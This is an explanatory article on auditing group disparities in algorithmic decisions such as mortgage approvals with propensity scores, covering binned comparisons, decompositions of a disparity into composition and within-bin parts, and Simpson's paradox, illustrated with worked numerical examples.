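# Using Propensity Scores to Audit Group Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions

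## Group disparities and the propensity score

Algorithms now make or influence many decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, and auditors check whether those decisions disadvantage some groups more than others. They can use the propensity score, which is the probability that a person belongs to a particular group given the person's other characteristics. An auditor sorts people by this score and then compares the groups' outcomes among people with similar scores. Statisticians devised the score in the early 1980s for medical studies without randomly assigned treatments. Researchers later used it to compare social groups, which requires fewer assumptions.

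The audit measures the group disparity, which is the mean decision in the protected group minus the mean decision among everyone else. If D is the decision, and A is 1 for members of the protected group and 0 for everyone else, the disparity is E[D | A=1] − E[D | A=0]. When D is a yes-or-no decision, the two means are rates.

In *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data*, García and Garriga (2026) found that U.S. lenders denied 27.2 percent of Black applicants for home-purchase loans in 2024 and 12.1 percent of White applicants. If D = 1 denotes a denial and the data include only these two groups, the disparity is 15.1 percentage points.

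Machine-learning researchers call a disparity of zero statistical parity, and they often report the ratio of the group rates instead of the difference used here. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) defines the disparate impact ratio as the smaller group rate divided by the larger, with 0.8 as a common legal minimum. This ratio depends on whether approvals or denials are counted. In the 2024 mortgage figures, it is 72.8/87.9, or 0.83, for approvals, which is above the minimum, and 12.1/27.2, or 0.44, for denials, which is well below it. The difference is 15.1 points in both cases, apart from its sign.

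A raw disparity can come from two places, and the number alone does not separate them. Imagine a lender that looks only at credit scores and denies 40 percent of low scorers and 10 percent of high scorers, whatever their group. If 60 percent of protected applicants have low scores, against 20 percent of the others, this lender denies 28 percent of protected applicants and 16 percent of the others. Now imagine a different lender, whose protected applicants have exactly the same credit scores as everyone else, but who adds 12 points to their chance of denial. The rates could again be 28 and 16. In symbols, with X for an applicant's characteristics, each group's rate is a sum:

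E[D | A=a] = Σₓ P(X=x | A=a) · E[D | A=a, X=x]

The groups can differ in how common each set of characteristics is, or in how the lender treats the people who have it.

In real lending, the characteristics differ considerably between groups. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential records from 2018 and 2019, when lenders denied about 18 percent of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. Black applicants' credit scores were over 40 points lower on average. After adjusting for credit score, debt payments, loan size relative to the home's value, and the recommendations of race-blind underwriting software, Bhutta and colleagues found a remaining gap of about 2 percentage points. García and Garriga, whose public data contain no credit scores, found a gap of 7.8 points after their own adjustments. The studies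 cover different years, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the missing credit scores are a likely reason for the larger gap. Even a gap that characteristics account for can be unfair, because the characteristics may themselves reflect discrimination elsewhere, for instance in the labour market.

The natural remedy, comparing people with identical characteristics, quickly becomes impractical as the number of characteristics grows. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics make over a million possible combinations, and most of those will contain members of only one group or nobody at all.

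### From medical treatments to group membership

Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, addressed the same problem with patients. Outside a randomised trial, treated and untreated patients usually differ before treatment starts, so a plain comparison of outcomes mixes the effect of the treatment with those earlier differences. Rosenbaum and Rubin combined all the observed characteristics into one number, the propensity score, which is the probability of receiving the treatment given those characteristics.

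Rosenbaum and Rubin tried the propensity score on 1,515 patients with coronary artery disease, 590 of whom had bypass surgery while the rest were treated with drugs. The two groups differed on all 74 measured characteristics. For each characteristic, Rosenbaum and Rubin computed an F statistic, which grows with the difference between the group means; the median was 10.9 and the smallest 4.0. They then estimated every patient's probability of surgery and divided the patients by that probability into five bins of 303, following a rule of thumb about how much bias five bins remove. The top bin held 234 surgical patients and the bottom bin 26. Within the bins, the median F statistic fell to 0.2 and the largest to 3.6, which is better balance than random assignment within each bin would be expected to produce.

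In an audit, group membership takes the place of treatment. The score becomes

e(x) = P(A=1 | X=x),

the probability of belonging to the protected group, given a stated set of other characteristics X. Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis*, made the substitution explicitly, with the protected group as the treatment group and everyone else as the control group. Li and Li (2022), in *Using propensity scores for racial disparities analysis*, defended it for research on health care, where some researchers had hesitated to use a tool so closely tied to causal claims. Scholars dispute whether race or sex can be a cause in the way a drug can, but the score itself does not depend on the answer.

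The substitution does change how to read the number. Behind a patient's score lies some process that led to surgery or to drugs. Nobody assigns applicants to a race on the strength of their credit files, so in an audit e(x) is just a frequency: if e(x) = 0.4, then 40 percent of the applicants with characteristics x belong to the protected group. Bayes' rule shows what drives it:

e(x) / (1 − e(x)) = [p / (1 − p)] · [P(X=x | A=1) / P(X=x | A=0)]

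Here p = P(A=1) is the protected group's share of all applicants. Within one pool of applicants, the score ranks people by how much more common their characteristics are inside the protected group than outside it. It does not measure creditworthiness. The same person would get a higher score at a bank where the protected group makes up a larger share of applicants, and the score can also change if the auditor adds a characteristic to X.

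The designers of a randomised trial know the propensity score because they set it, but an auditor has to estimate it from records that include A. The usual method is logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum of the characteristics and converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. *An Introduction to Propensity Score Methods for Reducing the Effects of Confounding* (Austin, 2011) lists random forests, boosting and neural networks among the alternatives.

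### The balancing property

The propensity score is useful because, among people with the same score, the characteristics X have the same distribution in both groups. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved this balancing property, which is written X ⊥ A | e(X) and means that X and A are independent given the score.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose first that the auditor knows all of a person's characteristics. The score is a function of X, so it adds nothing to them:

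P(A=1 | X, e(X)) = P(A=1 | X) = e(X)

Now suppose the auditor knows only the score. The probability of membership is then an average over all the sets of characteristics that share this score:

P(A=1 | e(X)) = E[ P(A=1 | X) | e(X) ] = E[ e(X) | e(X) ] = e(X)

Because the two probabilities are equal, an auditor who knows the score learns nothing more about A from the rest of X. Independence is symmetric, so the auditor also learns nothing more about X from A, and the two groups must have the same mix of characteristics at that score.

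This proof holds for any yes-or-no A and any X. It doesn't involve a decision D, a later outcome, or any assumption about what causes what. Rosenbaum and Rubin add a causal assumption only afterwards, to interpret a difference in outcomes as the effect of a treatment. They assume that, among patients with the same X, the treatment a patient gets is unrelated to how that patient would fare under either treatment.

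Li and Li rely on this separation. They argue that a causal comparison typically requires that one person's treatment not affect another's outcome, that each treatment come in a single version, that no confounder go unmeasured, and that every person have some chance of being in either group. A "controlled descriptive comparison", meaning a difference between groups after adjustment for stated characteristics, needs only the last of these conditions. Frölich (2007), in *Propensity score matching without conditional independence assumption*, had already shown that matching on the score does not depend on the assumption of no unmeasured confounders. He applied it to the gender wage gap among British graduates and found that degree subject explained a substantial part of the gap. This is the kind of descriptive finding an auditor wants, and it would hold even if some unmeasured trait also affected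 wages.

Such weak assumptions give only a modest guarantee. The property covers only the characteristics in X. If an auditor leaves credit scores out of X, two groups with equal propensity scores may still have very different credit scores.

It also requires equal scores, but in practice an auditor works with scores that are only close. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1981), in *The Central Role of the Propensity Score in Observational Studies*, a report that preceded the article, gave a bound on the resulting error. If an approximate score is always within ε of the true one, then among people with the same approximate score, learning someone's full characteristics changes the probability of membership by less than 2ε.

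### Equal scores do not mean similar people

It is tempting to read "same propensity score" as "similar applicant". That reading is wrong, as a small invented pool of 650 applicants shows.

| Credit score | Down payment | Protected group | Everyone else | e(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Small | 90 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Low | Large | 60 | 90 | 0.4 |
| High | Small | 20 | 30 | 0.4 |
| High | Large | 30 | 270 | 0.1 |

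Two applicants can have the same propensity score even though a lender might have sound reasons to approve one and refuse the other. For example, one applicant might have a low credit score and a large down payment, while the other has a high credit score and a small down payment. If 40 percent of the applicants of each kind belong to the protected group, both applicants have a propensity score of 0.4.

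Protected applicants and others with the same propensity score have the same mix of credit scores. At a propensity score of 0.4, 60 of the 80 protected applicants and 90 of the 120 others have low credit scores, which is 75 percent of each group. Across the whole pool, the figures are 75 percent for protected applicants and 33 percent for others. Holding the propensity score fixed therefore removes a large difference between the groups, though individuals with the same propensity score can still differ.

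For the same reason, a comparison at equal scores does not test what computer scientists call individual fairness, the principle that similar individuals should get similar treatment. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) attributes the difficulty of applying this principle to the number of characteristics involved, which makes it hard to say how similar two people are. Propensity scores avoid this problem because they are used to compare groups rather than pairs of people.

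Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In the invented pool, a protected applicant and another applicant drawn at random from those scoring 0.4 will differ 37.5 percent of the time. King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, object that other methods could have removed this kind of imbalance by matching on the characteristics themselves. Wan (2024), in *Propensity Score Matching*, replies that the differences are due to chance and average out to zero over many pairs, because the low credit score falls on the protected side of a mismatched pair as often as on the other side. Wan's argument is adequate for comparing the mean decisions of two large groups. It is less adequate when a bin holds a few dozen people, since chance can then leave the groups visibly different, as can happen in a small randomised trial.

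### Overlap

These comparisons require overlap, which means that people with any given characteristics x are found in both groups, so that 0 < e(x) < 1. Suppose X includes the applicant's neighbourhood, and every applicant from one neighbourhood belongs to the protected group. Then e(x) = 1 there, and E[D | A=0, X=x] is undefined because there is nobody to average over. No statistical technique can show how the lender treats people from that neighbourhood who are outside the protected group, because none of them applied.

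People with scores close to 0 or 1 are also hard to compare across groups. Li and Li compared the medical spending of 9,830 White and 1,446 Asian adults in an American survey, using health measures, age, gender and marital status to estimate each person's probability of being White. Many people, especially Asian respondents, had scores close to 1, partly because 87 percent of the sample was White, so even a person with unremarkable characteristics would have a high score. Estimates that relied heavily on these people had standard errors nearly five times as large as that of an estimate that focused on the range of scores where the two groups overlap.

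The more accurately the characteristics in X predict group membership, the fewer people an audit can compare. A proxy is any characteristic that carries information about group membership. Qureshi and colleagues drop near-perfect proxies before they estimate the propensity score.

### Three ways to use the score

Where overlap holds, an auditor can use the score in three ways. Binning sorts people into bins by score and compares the two groups' mean decisions within each bin. Matching pairs each member of the protected group with someone outside it who has a close score, and compares decisions across the pairs. Weighting, which Austin credits to a 1987 paper by Rosenbaum, keeps everyone but weights each person by the inverse of their probability of being in their own group, so that both weighted groups have the characteristics of the whole pool.

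## How a binned audit locates a disparity

Binning is the easiest of these methods to follow, because the whole result fits in a table with one row per bin. An auditor needs records of each person's characteristics, group and decision to produce the table.

### From records to a table

The auditor first chooses X, the characteristics on which to make the groups comparable. Qureshi and colleagues shortlist characteristics that correlate strongly with both group membership and the decision, and let an expert in the field make the final selection. They warn against including too many, because some estimated scores may then be exactly 0 or 1, which violates overlap. The auditor then estimates e(x) for everyone.

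Next the auditor sorts people by score and divides them into bins. Most researchers use five bins with equal numbers of people, and some use ten. *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* traces this practice to Rosenbaum and Rubin, who found that five equal bins removed over 90 percent of the bias due to each characteristic, meaning the part of the difference in outcomes that arises because the two groups differ in that characteristic. It also recommends repeating the analysis with other numbers of bins.

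Before looking at any decisions, the auditor checks that people in the same bin are comparable across groups. The usual measure is the standardized difference, which is the gap between the two groups' means on a characteristic divided by that characteristic's standard deviation. Li and Li cite a rule of thumb that it should be below 0.1. If credit scores have a standard deviation of 60 points, the groups' average scores should be less than 6 points apart.

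Many researchers skip this check or do it badly. *A review of the use of propensity score diagnostics* covered 894 medical articles and found that about a fifth reported no check at all. Among the rest, the most common check was a significance test, which is a poor choice because its result depends on the number of people, so a small bin can pass even when its two groups differ a good deal. Knowing that the regression predicts group membership accurately doesn't help much either. Austin (2009) writes in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* that the validity of a matched comparison depends on whether the matched groups have similar characteristics, and the same is true of a comparison within a bin.

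If the groups still differ, the auditor can add a few terms to the regression, such as the product of two characteristics, or use narrower bins, and check again. Repeated attempts are harmless if the auditor has not yet seen the decisions, because nobody can steer the model towards a preferred answer without them. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), who use propensity scores to compare an algorithm's uncertainty across groups, likewise fix their list of characteristics before the final analysis.

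The auditor then counts the members of each group in each bin and computes each group's mean decision there. A bin with only one group has no gap to report, so the auditor must set it aside and state how many people it held.

The following table shows the result for invented data on 2,000 loan applicants, half of them in the protected group. Here D = 1 means approval, so a negative gap means the lender approved protected applicants less often.

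| Bin | Protected | Others | Approved, protected | Approved, others | Within-bin gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest scores) | 40 | 360 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 2 | 120 | 280 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 4 | 280 | 120 | 45% | 50% | −5 points |
| 5 (highest scores) | 360 | 40 | 30% | 40% | −10 points |

Overall, the lender approved 470 of the 1,000 protected applicants and 680 of the 1,000 others, so the disparity is 47 − 68 = −21 percentage points. Apart from sampling error, the two groups have the same approval rates in the bottom three bins and different rates in the top two. But the gap in every bin is much smaller than 21 points. Most of the disparity must therefore arise because approval rates fall with each higher bin and protected applicants are concentrated in the upper bins.

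### Splitting the disparity in two

A short calculation separates the two sources. Let aₖ be the share of all protected people who fall in bin k, and bₖ the share of everyone else who does. Let d₁ₖ and d₀ₖ be the mean decisions for protected people and others in that bin. Each group's overall mean is an average of its bin means, weighted by these shares:

disparity = Σₖ aₖ d₁ₖ − Σₖ bₖ d₀ₖ

Now subtract and add back Σₖ aₖ d₀ₖ. This is the approval rate that protected applicants would have if, in every bin, the lender approved them as often as the others. Rearranging gives

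disparity = Σₖ aₖ (d₁ₖ − d₀ₖ) + Σₖ (aₖ − bₖ) d₀ₖ

The first sum is the within-bin part, an average of the gaps in each bin, weighted by each bin's share of the protected group. The second is the composition part, which is zero if the two groups are spread over the bins in the same way or if everyone else's approval rate is the same in every bin.

In the example, the shares aₖ are 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36 percent, and the shares bₖ are the same figures in reverse order. The in-between approval rate is 52 percent. Composition accounts for the drop from 68 to 52 percent (−16 points), and the within-bin gaps account for the drop from 52 to 47 percent (−5 points). The within-bin gaps amount to 50 missing approvals per 1,000 protected applicants, with 14 in bin 4 and 36 in bin 5.

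The split predates algorithmic auditing. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a version that separated differences in death rates from differences in the age, sex and race of populations. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, working independently of her and of each other, used regression to split wage differences in a similar way. Wage researchers call the composition part "explained" and the remainder "unexplained". Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that the two methods give the same results when the outcome is yes-or-no, the characteristics are categories, and the regression is an ordinary linear one.

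They also note that Kitagawa's method needs only shares and rates. A lender could therefore give an outside auditor the head counts and approval rates in the table above without disclosing anyone's file. The auditor could redo the split from these figures but couldn't check whether the bins were balanced.

The split also depends on which group's approval rates serve as the reference. The in-between rate above keeps protected people in their own bins and applies everyone else's approval rates. One could equally keep the others in their bins and apply the protected group's rates, which in the example gives −1 within bins and −20 for composition. Both versions lead to the same broad conclusion here, but they can disagree in other data. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, compared deaths among men and women in intensive care, using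 139 subsets of one set of patient records. When they switched the reference group, at least one of the two parts changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a large pretrained model.

Many of those reversals could be due to chance, since only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were significant at the 5 percent level. Among patients with moderately raised heart rates, men died more often than women by 3.5 percentage points. Differences in the patients' condition at admission added 2.1 points to this gap with women as the reference, but subtracted 0.7 points with men as the reference, although the second figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Quintero and colleagues advise analysts always to report both versions. In a binned audit this adds one line, and the composition part can change sign only if the two groups' approval rates follow different patterns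 across the bins, which would be visible in the table.

The same method works if D records whether a model's prediction about a person was wrong, in which case the disparity is a difference in error rates. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) consider the case where an outcome depends on people's characteristics in the same way in every group, but the characteristics are distributed differently. Even the best possible model will then generally have different average performance across groups, because one group contains a larger share of people whose outcomes are hard to predict. The entire difference in error rates in this case comes from the groups' composition, and an auditor who looked only at the two averages might wrongly conclude that the model works less well for one group than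 for similar people in the other.

### When the bins contradict the total

The two parts can have opposite signs. Suppose the lender in the example instead approves protected applicants 5 points more often than others in every bin, at rates of 85, 75, 65, 55 and 45 percent. The protected group's overall approval rate is then 57 percent, still 11 points below the others' 68, because the within-bin part is +5 and the composition part is still −16.

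Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, though others had described it around 1900. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the death rate among known cases was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group. This is possible because each country's overall rate is an average of its age-group rates, weighted by the share of its cases in each group.

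The best-known case involving discrimination is graduate admissions at Berkeley. In autumn 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied, and the university admitted about 44 percent of the men and 35 percent of the women. The University of Toronto's *Confounding variables and Simpson's paradox* recounts that admissions were made separately for each major, and that within majors there seemed to be no bias against women. If the gaps within majors were close to zero, the 9-point difference must have arisen because women applied more often to majors that admitted few people. An auditor who based the propensity score on major alone would reach the same result, because e(x) would be the share of women among a major's applicants, and each bin would hold majors with similar shares.

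A reversal requires two conditions. First, the groups must be distributed differently over the bins, because the composition part is zero when aₖ = bₖ for every bin. Second, the two groups' ranges of bin approval rates must overlap. If one group's lowest bin rate were higher than the other group's highest, its overall approval rate would be higher under any weights.

How often reversals happen in practice is less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which at most about 3 percent of randomly generated tables showed one, but adds that this rate may not carry over to real data. It is probably a poor guide to propensity audits, because sorting people by propensity score spreads the two groups differently over the bins as long as the characteristics predict membership at all. An auditor should therefore expect the first condition to hold more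 often than in random tables.

Gao and colleagues found many partial reversals in real data. They studied algorithms that return a set of possible answers instead of one, with larger sets where the prediction is less certain, and compared the average set size between groups. In one task, the algorithms predicted people's occupations from American census survey data. Across a range of confidence settings for the 2014 data, the researchers counted 182 cases where the gap between men and women at one level of education had the opposite sign to the overall gap. In 94 of these, the opposing gaps were large enough to matter by the threshold they had set.

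They then used propensity scores to reweight both groups to the same mix of characteristics. The count fell to 114, with only one instance above the threshold. In another task, which predicted income in 2017 and compared racial groups, the count rose from 182 to 202, but the number above the threshold fell from 27 to zero. Differences in composition therefore account for nearly all of the large contradictions in these data, but small ones remain and can become more numerous.

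The raw disparity is still real even if it reverses within the bins. In the modified example, protected applicants receive 110 fewer approvals per 1,000 than the others, and someone concerned with access to credit has reason to care about that. The bins show only that the disparity doesn't come from how the lender treats people with the same propensity score.

### Which parts have a location

The composition part of the disparity is a sum with one term per bin, but these terms can mislead an auditor who wants to know which bins it comes from. In the original example, the terms are −25.6, −11.2, 0, +8 and +12.8, which add up to −16 points. Read literally, the positive terms mean that the top two bins make the disparity smaller, even though protected applicants are most concentrated and approval rates are lowest in those bins.

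That reading is wrong because the terms are arbitrary. Both sets of shares sum to 1, so the differences aₖ − bₖ sum to zero, and subtracting any constant c from every d₀ₖ leaves the total unchanged:

Σₖ (aₖ − bₖ)(d₀ₖ − c) = Σₖ (aₖ − bₖ) d₀ₖ − c · Σₖ (aₖ − bₖ) = Σₖ (aₖ − bₖ) d₀ₖ

The individual terms, however, change completely, as these results for four values of c show.

| Bin | c = 0 | c = 40 | c = 60 | c = 80 |
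|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −25.6 | −12.8 | −6.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −11.2 | −4.8 | −1.6 | +1.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +8.0 | +1.6 | −1.6 | −4.8 |
| 5 | +12.8 | 0 | −6.4 | −12.8 |
| Total | −16.0 | −16.0 | −16.0 | −16.0 |

With c = 40, most of the composition part seems to come from the bottom bin, where protected applicants are scarce. With c = 80, most of it seems to come from the top bin, where they are common. With c = 60, the top and bottom bins contribute equally.

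The composition part can be described as moves between bins. The top bin holds 36 percent of protected applicants and 4 percent of the others, and in the bottom bin these figures are reversed. If 32 percent of protected applicants moved from the top bin to the bottom one, the approval rate for those applicants would rise from 40 to 80 percent, adding 12.8 points to the group's average. Moving another 16 percent from bin 4 to bin 2 would add 3.2 points, eliminating the 16-point composition part. Every such move has a starting bin and a destination, and the data cannot show which of the two is responsible.

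Economists know this problem from wage regressions, where the analyst has to leave out one category of a characteristic as the baseline. Giesecke and Jann (2024), in *Decomposition Methods in the Social Sciences*, illustrate it with the German wage gap between men and women in 2015. With low education as the baseline, the education category with the largest contribution to the explained part of the gap is intermediate vocational education, at −0.0083 on a logarithmic wage scale. When that category becomes the baseline, its contribution disappears and low education has the largest, at −0.0042. The total contribution of education is −0.0016 with either baseline.

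One common remedy is to measure each category against the average of all categories, which is c = 60 in the binned example. Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, points out that this is still somewhat arbitrary, since the average could be weighted or unweighted. Here both averages are 60 if the weights are the bins' sizes, because the bins are equally large. But an auditor could equally well measure against the others' overall approval rate of 68 percent, in which case the top bin contributes −9.0 points and the bottom bin −3.8. Such a convention may be convenient for a chart, but the auditor shouldn't present the result as a finding about where the disparity arises.

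Within-bin gaps, by contrast, stay the same when the analyst subtracts a constant from both rates. The gap in bin 5 is 30 − 40 = −10 points either way. Oaxaca and Ransom (1999), in *Identification in Detailed Wage Decompositions*, found that the contribution of a set of categories to the unexplained part depends on which category the analyst leaves out as the baseline. This happens because the regression divides each category's gap into the gap in the baseline category and a deviation from it, and this division changes with the baseline. The whole gap in each category stays the same, so their finding is consistent with the result for bins. Giesecke and Jann describe a calculation for wages that relies on these whole gaps, in which the analyst multiplies each industry's unexplained gap by the share of women who work there. The within-bin part applies the same calculation to bins, which gives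 −5 × 0.28 = −1.4 points for bin 4 and −10 × 0.36 = −3.6 points for bin 5. Other ways of averaging would change these contributions but not the gaps.

So the auditor can say that the unequal treatment of people with similar scores occurs in the top two bins. This is useful, because it tells the lender which applications to re-examine first. It is still a location on the scale of propensity scores, which is coarser than it may sound. Because the characteristics are balanced at any given score s, the gap there is an average of the gaps between people with identical characteristics:

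E[D | A=1, e(X)=s] − E[D | A=0, e(X)=s] = Σₓ P(X=x | e(X)=s) · (E[D | A=1, X=x] − E[D | A=0, X=x])

A bin can show no gap even when the lender treats people in it very unequally, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel in this average. In the earlier pool of 650 applicants, three quarters of the people with a propensity score of 0.4 had low credit scores and large down payments, and the rest had high credit scores and small down payments. If the lender approved protected applicants of the first kind 10 percentage points less often than other applicants of that kind, and protected applicants of the second kind 30 points more often, the gap at 0.4 would be 0.75 × (−10) + 0.25 × 30 = 0.

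An auditor can look for such cases by comparing the groups again within a bin, one characteristic at a time, but the samples soon become small. The method in *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (2025) instead searches directly for subpopulations, described by their characteristics, in which a disparity is especially large or runs the other way, and pairs each with a factor that might cause the disparity. A lender can act more easily on a description such as "applicants with low credit scores and large down payments" than on a range of propensity scores.

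## What the bins show when the algorithm never sees group membership

An algorithm responds only to its inputs, which often exclude group membership, whereas a loan officer who interviews applicants can react to anything about them, such as their accents or surnames. American credit card and car loan companies, for example, generally may not ask applicants their race, as Chen, Kallus and colleagues note in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019). When group membership A is excluded, the decision is D = f(X), where f is a group-blind rule, meaning it takes X but not A as input. If the auditor estimates the propensity score from the same X, they can predict the within-bin gaps without looking at any decisions. Apart from sampling error, the gaps shrink to zero as the bins get narrower, however large the overall disparity is.

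### Why the gaps vanish

Because of the balancing property, a decision that depends only on X must have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same propensity score. In symbols, X ⊥ A | e(X) implies f(X) ⊥ A | e(X), so for every score s

E[D | A=1, e(X)=s] = E[D | A=0, e(X)=s].

This holds whether the rule was designed sensibly, carelessly or maliciously. It also holds if the rule uses only some of the characteristics in X, or adds a random element unrelated to group membership.

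Suppose that, in the invented pool of 650 applicants, the lender approves everyone with a high credit score and refuses everyone else.

| e(x) | Approved, protected | Approved, others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 of 30 (100%) | 270 of 270 (100%) | 0 |
| 0.4 | 20 of 80 (25%) | 30 of 120 (25%) | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 of 90 (0%) | 0 of 60 (0%) | 0 |
| All applicants | 50 of 200 (25%) | 300 of 450 (67%) | −42 points |

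The gap between groups is zero at each propensity score, and a test set of people matched on that score would also show no disparity. But across the whole pool, the disparity is 42 points.

### Where the disparity goes

A short derivation shows what the 42 points consist of. Since A is either 0 or 1, the two group means are E[D | A=1] = E[DA] / p and E[D | A=0] = (E[D] − E[DA]) / (1−p). Subtracting the second from the first gives

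disparity = (E[DA] − p · E[D]) / (p(1−p)) = Cov(D, A) / (p(1−p)).

The covariance is positive if decisions tend to be higher for protected people and negative if they tend to be lower. So far this is true of any decision. For a group-blind rule, everyone with the same X gets the same decision, so A can give way to its average among those people, which is the propensity score:

E[f(X) · A] = E[f(X) · E[A | X]] = E[f(X) · e(X)].

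The average of e(X) over all applicants is p, so

disparity = Cov(f(X), e(X)) / (p(1−p)).

The whole disparity of a group-blind rule therefore comes from how its decisions change with the propensity score. The covariance doesn't use anyone's actual group membership, which is useful when the records lack it.

The same formula has a more intuitive form. Putting e(X) in the place of f(X) shows that the difference between the two groups' mean scores is Var(e(X)) / (p(1−p)). Dividing one equation by the other and rearranging gives

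disparity = [Cov(f(X), e(X)) / Var(e(X))] × (mean score of the protected group − mean score of the others).

The term in square brackets is the slope of the line that best fits the decisions plotted against the scores. In the pool, the mean scores are 0.445 and 0.247, a difference of 0.198. The slope is −2.10, so the approval rate falls by about 21 percentage points for every 0.1 rise in the score. Multiplying the difference by the slope gives −0.42.

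A group-blind rule can therefore have a large disparity only if its inputs carry much information about group membership and its decisions are correlated with that information. For example, a rule that approved applicants by lottery would have no disparity even if X revealed everyone's group.

### A lender who sorts by likely group

Suppose a lender approves every applicant whose propensity score is below 0.5 and rejects everyone else. Suppose also that the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half of all applicants belong to the protected group. An auditor who uses ten bins of equal width will find that the lender approves everyone in the bottom five and nobody in the top five, so the gap in approval rates between the groups is zero in every bin.

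Yet the lender approves 25 percent of protected applicants and 75 percent of the others. The formula gives the same disparity of −50 percentage points, since the covariance is 0.125 − 0.25 = −0.125, which is then divided by 0.25. No other group-blind rule that approves half of these applicants has a larger disparity against the protected group, because any other rule would have to approve some applicants with higher scores in place of some with lower ones. The lender sorts applicants only by their likely group, even though it never looks at anyone's recorded group and treats people with equal scores identically.

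With five bins instead of ten, the middle bin would run from 0.4 to 0.6 and include the cutoff. In that bin, the lender approves 45 percent of protected applicants and 55 percent of the others. This gap of 10 points arises because protected applicants are more common towards the upper end of the bin. In a bin only 0.02 wide around the cutoff, the gap would be 1 point, so a more careful audit with narrower bins makes this lender look better.

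An ordinary lender could produce the same pattern. Chen and colleagues describe a city with two neighbourhoods, where the richer one has 70 applicants from the advantaged group and 30 from the disadvantaged group, and the poorer one has the reverse. The lender approves only applicants with a high income, who are all the applicants in the richer neighbourhood. There is no gap within either neighbourhood, but across the city the lender approves 70 percent of the advantaged group and 30 percent of the disadvantaged group. The propensity score is 0.3 in the richer neighbourhood and 0.7 in the poorer one, so this lender makes the same decisions as one who approves people with scores below 0.5.

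Whether these two lenders are equally at fault depends on why each one used income, which the table doesn't show. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) distinguishes between a proxy's capacity to reveal group membership, its actual use in a decision, and its use because it has that capacity. Income has the same capacity in both cases and affects the decisions in the same way, but a lender who chose it because it predicts repayment has a defence that a lender who chose it because it reveals group membership lacks.

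Balanced decisions within bins therefore don't show that an algorithm is fair, but a steep slope along the propensity scale doesn't show that it's unfair either. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, make a similar point about medical models from which researchers can recover a patient's group. If a disease or its symptoms are more common in one group, even a model that had learned only medically relevant features would reveal group membership. An auditor who finds a steep slope needs to ask which characteristics produce it and whether the decision-maker has a good reason to use them.

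### When an algorithm's bins do show a gap

Some audits of algorithms will find real gaps, such as the 5- and 10-point gaps in the top two bins of the earlier table of 2,000 applicants. If an algorithm had made those decisions and the gaps persisted as the bins got narrower, a group-blind rule based on the auditor's X could not explain them.

One possibility is that the algorithm uses A. Write g(x) for the gap between protected people and others with the same characteristics x. The covariance between decision and group then has a second term:

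Cov(D, A) = Cov(E[D | X], e(X)) + E[e(X)(1 − e(X)) · g(X)].

For a group-blind rule, g(x) is zero everywhere and the second term disappears. If the algorithm does use A, the factor e(x)(1 − e(x)) gives most weight to gaps among people with propensity scores near 0.5, where the groups are most evenly mixed. Language models can easily break group-blindness, since a user can give them the whole application. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) varied the applicant's stated race and credit score in real loan applications. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical ones.

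A gap can also arise when the algorithm uses inputs missing from the auditor's X. Suppose the lender in the pool of 650 approves everyone with a large down payment and no one else, but the auditor's records contain only credit scores. Among applicants with low credit scores, 40 percent of the protected group and 60 percent of the others have large down payments. Among those with high scores, the figures are 60 and 90 percent. The auditor will find gaps of 20 and 30 points, even though the lender ignores group membership. Adding down payments to X makes both gaps disappear.

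Tschantz gives the general reason, which is that fixing all of a model's inputs determines its output, but fixing only some leaves the rest free to vary with the group. The missing inputs may not be legitimate grounds for the decision, however. For example, if the algorithm read the name of a women's college from a job applicant's CV and the auditor's X omitted it, the resulting gap could look just like direct use of sex.

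Group-blind software can help researchers discover that their records are incomplete. Bhutta and colleagues used data from race-blind underwriting systems to show that their mortgage records lacked some risk factors, and concluded that these factors explain at least part of the small gap in denials that remained after their adjustments. Their reasoning follows from the zero-gap result. If software without access to race treats two groups differently among people who look alike in the records, it must be using information that the records omit.

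Finally, the audit may be at fault. The bins may be too wide, or the regression may have estimated the scores badly, so that people in the same bin aren't comparable. An auditor who can query the algorithm can separate this from the other explanations by submitting the same inputs several times and changing only the group. If the decision never changes, and X includes every input, then the true gap at each score is zero. Any gap that remains in the table comes from error in the scores and the bins, plus chance, and its size suggests how much to trust the same method on decisions made by people.

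### Outcomes and errors can still differ

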